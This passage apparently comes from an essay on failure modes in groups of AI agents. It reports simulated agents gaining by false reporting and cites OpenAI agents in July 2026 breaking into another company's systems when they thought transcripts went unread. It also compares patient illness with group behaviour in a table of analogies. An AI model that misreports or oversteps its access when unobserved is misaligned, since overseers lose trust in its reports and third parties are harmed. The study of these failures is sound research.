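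| Keeping information honest and current | Some simulated agents gain by reporting falsely | Inspect 10 per cent of reports | Accuracy rises from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent |
| Using the information | The final model has useful evidence in an awkward form | Show the same passages in order | Accuracy is 6.7 points higher than with a structured summary |

The small model in the first two rows has 8 billion parameters and the large one has 70 billion, and both had the same number of attempts. Han also ran versions that kept a procedure but removed what was supposed to make it work. In one test, checking the reports' claims was 50 points better than checking only their format. Penalties for false reports did not help when inspectors couldn't recognise a false report.

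Changing the rules did not always help. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, gained nothing from the new rules in the three tasks where Han tested it, apparently because it could do the same work directly from the raw material. Better members can therefore make some rules unnecessary, although DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot from them. The result on false reporting comes only from simulated agents. When Han tried to repeat it with real language models, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. Most of the tasks were also artificial, and some comparisons used only ten or twenty cases.

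Han took the four points of failure from research on human groups, without assuming that AI agents share human psychology. In 65 studies of human groups, for example, members discussed what everybody already knew much more than what only one of them knew. Comparing AI agents with a human group meets Bartha's conditions better than comparing them with an individual's illness. A group of people or programs can't use a fact if the only member who knows it never shares it. For many predictions about a population of AI agents, human groups may therefore be a better guide than individual patients.

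The right repair depends on where the fault lies. Averaging the agents' answers helps if their errors are incoherent, and it only requires a change in the rules. If every copy makes the same mistake, somebody has to retrain or replace the model. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 probably needed both kinds of repair: a reliable notice that nobody read the transcripts, and training that made them less willing to break into another company's systems.

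### Five inferences from a patient to a group

Each inference below starts from a feature of an individual's illness and predicts the same feature in a group. The inference is sound if the connection that produces the feature in the patient also operates in the group. It is unsound if we have no good reason to expect that connection there, and untested if the connection is plausible but we lack the measurements to check it.

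| What happens in the patient | What we infer about the group | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people with heart failure breathe in waves because a signal arrives late | A shop that reacts strongly to old sales figures will have swings in its stock, and newer figures will reduce them | Sound | A delayed correction causes the swings in both |
| People with bipolar disorder often become depressed after mania | A boom will end in a slump | Unsound | Nobody has shown that the cause of the depression operates in an economy, which may slump for other reasons |
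| A person with a delusion keeps it despite good evidence | A group that has held a false belief for years will also ignore good evidence | Unsound | The group may never have received the evidence, or its members may be copying one another and change course when the evidence becomes public |
| A patient may keep a delusion because the brain gives prior beliefs too much weight | A committee that keeps a failed forecast is giving it too much weight, and will change slowly even if its new evidence is reliable | Untested | Somebody would have to measure the weights in both, and the committee may have other reasons to keep the forecast |
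| A relaxation exercise calms an anxious person | A relaxation text will stop a population of AI agents from spreading a false alarm | Untested | Such texts lower the anxiety scores of single models, but the scores do not show whether the agents would pass on fewer alarms |
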